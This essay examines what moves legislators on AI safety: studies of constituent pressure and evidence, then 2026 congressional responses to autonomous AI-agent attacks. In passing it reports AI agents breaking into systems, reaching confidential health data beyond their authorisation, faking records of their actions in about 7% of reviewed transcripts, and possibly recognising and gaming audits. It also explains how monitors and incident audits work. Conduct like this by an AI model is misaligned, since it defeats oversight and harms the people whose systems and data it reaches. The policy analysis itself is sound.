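David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state politicians to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues, including gun control and health care. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made the larger errors. One likely reason is that Republican voters had been contacting politicians more often. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

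If legislators make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate support for regulation. But if they make this mistake because they hear mostly from conservatives, it may be smaller for AI, since most Republican voters also want more regulation.

Accurate polling of their districts can change how legislators vote. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled New Mexico voters about a proposed tax rebate and gave a random half of the 70 state representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their district wanted. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) had less success when they invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% did so, and their guesses about those opinions were no more accurate afterwards. The New Mexico poll covered a new proposal that members were about to vote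 on, which may explain the difference. Legislators cannot learn from a national poll on AI what their own district thinks, either of AI or of a particular bill.

### Letters and phone calls

Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) had constituents call randomly chosen Michigan legislators in support of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. In an earlier experiment, Bergan (2009) found that emails also won votes for a workplace smoking ban in New Hampshire.

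Both estimates are imprecise because a state has few legislators to study. Members of Congress represent many more people than state legislators do and receive far more messages, so each call probably has less effect. Industry groups could also organise their own calls about AI.

A campaign's influence on legislators also depends on where its supporters live. A safety campaign with 20,000 active members spread evenly across the United States would have about 46 in each House district. Opponents of a data centre need far fewer people to put the same pressure on a legislator, because most of them live near the site and share the same representatives.

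### Evidence, stories and demonstrations

Research can change policy when it points to a cheap, simple measure. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. Politicians are less open to evidence that touches their ideology. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians performance figures for service providers. They tended to misread figures that conflicted with their views on public and private services, and extra evidence made this worse.

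Ross Brownson and colleagues (2011) gave state policymakers briefs on breast cancer screening that focused on either data or a story. Legislators and their staff differed over which kind they would be most likely to use. This result doesn't support the common assumption among advocates that politicians prefer stories to statistics.

In an experiment on AI, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators, sending some a story, some expert information and some only a description of the think tank. Legislators engaged about as much with the story as with the expert information, and more with either than with the description. But the researchers measured engagement by actions such as clicking on a link, which doesn't show whether a legislator would vote for a bill.

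A demonstration can make a hidden danger easier to grasp. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether four popular chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that each chatbot refused at first but produced useful information within 12 hours. Hassan then began planning hearings. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. To judge the danger, a legislator would also need to know how much a planner could have found with a search engine. Because Hassan had asked for the test, her response doesn't show that a demonstration can persuade an indifferent senator.

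### What incidents do to lawmaking

Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in American state legislatures over the following year by about 15%. The number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 75% where Republicans controlled the legislature, but the researchers found no significant effect on laws where Democrats did.

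Guns divide the parties much more than AI does, so the pattern may not carry over. But it shows that legislators can introduce a burst of bills without passing any, and that the party in power may draw a different lesson from an event than campaigners expect. After an AI attack, one legislator might demand limits on AI agents while another wants faster development of AI defences.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

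Local US officials' views on AI shifted greatly after ChatGPT's release. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in 2022, before the release, and 504 in 2023, after it.

| Local officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
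| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

If each survey included 200 Republicans, sampling error could account for a change of about nine points, far less than the 25 points the researchers found. They could not rule out other causes, but the timing suggests officials can change their minds about regulation without a disaster.

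About half of the officials (52%) said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they were. A majority (57%) also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Many local governments have since had to rule on data centres, but those rulings require different knowledge from decisions about AI models.

The survey is out of date because the officials answered before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems. It also left out state and federal legislators. Congress is harder to survey because few offices take part. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019), for example, surveyed only 101 senior congressional staff for their study of how well staff knew public opinion. Repeating the local survey's questions would show whether Republican support lasted after President Trump came out against AI regulation.

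### Congress from July to December 2026

Some members of Congress were working on AI rules before the Hugging Face attack. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill from 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. After the attack, on 10 August, 19 House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

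The response grew much wider in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that his warning drew in legislators who rarely spoke about AI. A policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Some Republicans were suspicious, including Senator Ted Cruz, who shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with groups that fund liberal causes, though Cruz also called the danger "scary stuff". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

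Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of the talks called the resignation their main motivation. The resignation can't have prompted the bill itself, because Thune said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon may have made the senators hurry or made other members take an interest. His warning was not the only new pressure, because OpenAI began lobbying that week for compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

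Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But within days of the resignation, Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported objections from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, who was not part of the talks. By 15 September, Thune himself was unsure whether the bill would make progress.

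Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their argument that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts. The attacks gave them a new argument for an existing bill, much as Birkland's account of disasters would predict. Hawley also held a hearing on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that it ended without agreement on what to do next.

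Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders in mid-September. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* shows that they relied on METR and Redwood's review of the OpenAI agents. They cited its counts of agents and messages. The review also found that agents successfully faked records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The signatories included Lori Trahan, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who already had AI bills. The review gave them better evidence, but their letter doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

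Three other House members, all Democrats, directly asked five companies for a full inventory of unauthorised access by AI models by 2 October, according to *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, a Turkish news report in Cumhuriyet. Later, Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. Such requests have no legal force, and a minority party cannot normally issue subpoenas, but Democrats will gain that power in January.

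### Statements, bills and laws

Dozens of members of Congress called for action that autumn, but a call for action, a bill and a law are very different achievements.

| Form | Example from 2026 | What it obliges AI companies to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A call for a special session on AI | Nothing |
| Letter | The request for 48-hour incident reports | Nothing |
| Voluntary accord | The September agreement between Trump and AI executives | Nothing a court could enforce |
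| Policy framework | Cantwell's six principles | Nothing |
| Introduced bill | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme | Nothing unless Congress enacts it |
| State law | California's SB 813 | Binding duties within its scope |

By early December, none of the federal AI safety bills described here had become law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take office in January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

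Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many competing proposals, and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how one of them was changing. The main House proposals differ in what they would require and how far they would go.

| House proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require published safety plans, independent reviews and incident reports, and block state laws on AI development for three years |
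| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Block only weaker state laws, and add audits of AI that helps to build new AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make companies able to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
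| CLAIM Act (draft) | Trahan | Make developers liable when their systems do things that would be unlawful for a person |

Obernolte had not agreed to the revisions, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She would then have a bill that more Democrats and safety advocates could support, but she might lose the Republican help it needs in the Senate.

### Why support may not become law

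From January, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Senators can filibuster, or block a vote on, any bill that lacks 60 supporters, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, which would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

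Trump might not veto every proposal, since he had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches. Supporters could also attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. In late 2026 members were trying to do this with limits on exports of AI chips. People worried about China support those limits, but the limits do not require anyone to test a model.

Senators can also pass a minor bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to try this with a bill on a kill switch that companies would control. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. His plan and Lieu's both use the phrase "kill switch", but only Lieu's would let the government order a shutdown.

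Committees also compete for control over AI policy. Several Democrats wanted a select committee on AI, so that one group of members could build expertise and write a single bill. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own powers. These leaders have a reasonable argument, because AI affects banking, defence and energy, which the existing committees already know. Earlier AI working groups also produced little beyond proposals. But a company may find it easier to block a bill when several committees each claim part of it.

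Lobbying is hard to assess from outside. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and other companies publicly welcomed oversight but sometimes privately warned against rules they thought too burdensome. Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when the group said the people coming were donors. But access does not guarantee votes, and field experiments by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) in two state legislatures found no clear effect of lobbying on what legislators did.

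Some legislators publicly cite fear of losing to China as a reason for inaction. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Johnson's view that a moratorium would mean "we will lose our edge to China". This is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone. It is a weaker objection to incident reports, which would take staff time but need not delay a model by months. Supporters of an international agreement reply that an uncontrolled AI would also endanger China, though an agreement would still need a way to check compliance.

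Even people who accept the danger disagree about the remedy. Cantwell wants enforceable federal standards and independent testing. Senator Thom Tillis, who rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, wanted the industry to write rules that Congress might later put into law. Hawley prefers to make developers pay for harm. Coxon's warning produced support for policies that he did not recommend. In Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*, he favours letting the companies regulate themselves while Congress works on a long-term framework, and doubts that kill switches will keep working.

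### A Californian law and a British campaign

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report compared AI with tobacco and fossil fuels, whose producers had known more about the dangers than they told the public. It recommended greater transparency, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used these recommendations to amend and promote his weaker bill, SB 53, which was enacted in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers.

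Wiener relied mainly on expert advice and historical cases, not on a shocking incident or a named victim. The expert report came out between the veto and the signature, but SB 53 also dropped some of the duties that companies had most opposed, including the shutdown requirement. Newsom may have signed because the report persuaded him or because the new bill required less of companies.

The campaign group ControlAI has tried to persuade British parliamentarians in individual meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez reports that most of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. The group asks them to sign a statement that opens with warnings of extinction from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders, and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had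 signed by December 2025.

This suggests that a warning about extinction need not alienate politicians, even though extinction ranked last in a message test with the American public. But García Martínez had no comparison group, and politicians who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic. Signing also commits them to very little. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had published no bill when the hundredth parliamentarian signed.

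Wiener's effort and the British one both relied on experts, so the kind of evidence does not explain why only Wiener's produced a law. Wiener could introduce a bill, amend it and get it to the governor. In Britain, the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and backbenchers and peers who sign a statement can rarely make the government legislate.

### Incident reports

ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, published a September letter in which a coalition called for compulsory independent audits. The coalition wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what models could do. Companies decide how much to disclose about their own tests, and when. The three House Democrats complained that an OpenAI agent had reached confidential data on an Australian government health portal in June and that the company had not given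 notice in time.

Compulsory reporting would give legislators regular evidence, but the number of reports can mislead them. Suppose two companies must report every incident they detect.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Share of incidents the company detects | 90% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 90 | 10 |
| Reported incidents per 100,000 runs | 9 | 10 |
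| Actual incidents per 100,000 runs | 10 | 50 |

Company A reports nine times as many incidents as Company B, even though Company B's agents misbehave five times as often. Dividing reported incidents by the number of runs makes the companies look almost equal, which is still wrong. A law that punishes companies for reporting many incidents would give Company A a reason to look for them less carefully.

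Amy Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership and closer teamwork had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. Similarly, AI incident reports might rise after a new law because agents have become more dangerous, because companies are running more of them, or because monitoring has improved.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify on that ground, although another part of the law covers some kinds of deception by a model. But a very broad definition would make the serious cases hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

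A 48-hour deadline gives legislators early notice but little certainty about what happened. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack became public six weeks after the attack, and a report written in the first two days would have missed much of what it covers. Companies also object that staff would have to write reports while still trying to stop an attack. A short first notice followed by a full report would partly address that objection. Publishing technical details could help attackers, so regulators may need a confidential version, with a summary for the public. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies.

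Reporting can also conflict with liability, because a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write as little as possible. American aviation deals with this by having NASA collect reports of near-accidents and remove the names, and pilots who report promptly can avoid some penalties. A similar scheme for AI would probably collect more reports, but voters might object if it protected a company whose negligence had harmed people.

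### Audits

An auditor could check whether a company detects the incidents it is supposed to report, for example by planting staged ones in its records and counting how many its monitors find. If Company B's monitors find 20 of 100 staged incidents, the auditor can divide the company's 10 reports by 0.2 and estimate that about 50 incidents happened. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the staged incidents resemble real ones, and a real agent may hide its actions better than an auditor can. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Hawley's hearing that companies already rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because the agents do too much for people to follow in detail.

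California has gone further than Congress here. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September, provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. The legislature had passed both before Coxon resigned. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes a bipartisan House bill from July that would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors of the most powerful models.

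An auditor's findings can depend on who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent checks showed that 59% did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

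That result bears directly on a bill Anthropic has drafted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk, and a federal judge would then decide whether to stop a release. The developer could pay its own evaluator as long as this did not affect the evaluator's independence, but the Gujarat auditors were also supposed to be independent. Congress could instead charge developers a fee and let the department assign the evaluators. However, few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies they would inspect.

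Critics also argue that small developers could not afford audits, so requiring them would protect the largest companies. Limiting the requirement to frontier developers answers much of this objection, although an open-source project could one day cross the threshold. A harder problem is that auditors can certify only what existing tests can measure. An audit that found no sign of dangerous behaviour could reassure legislators even if the model had recognised the test and behaved well during it.
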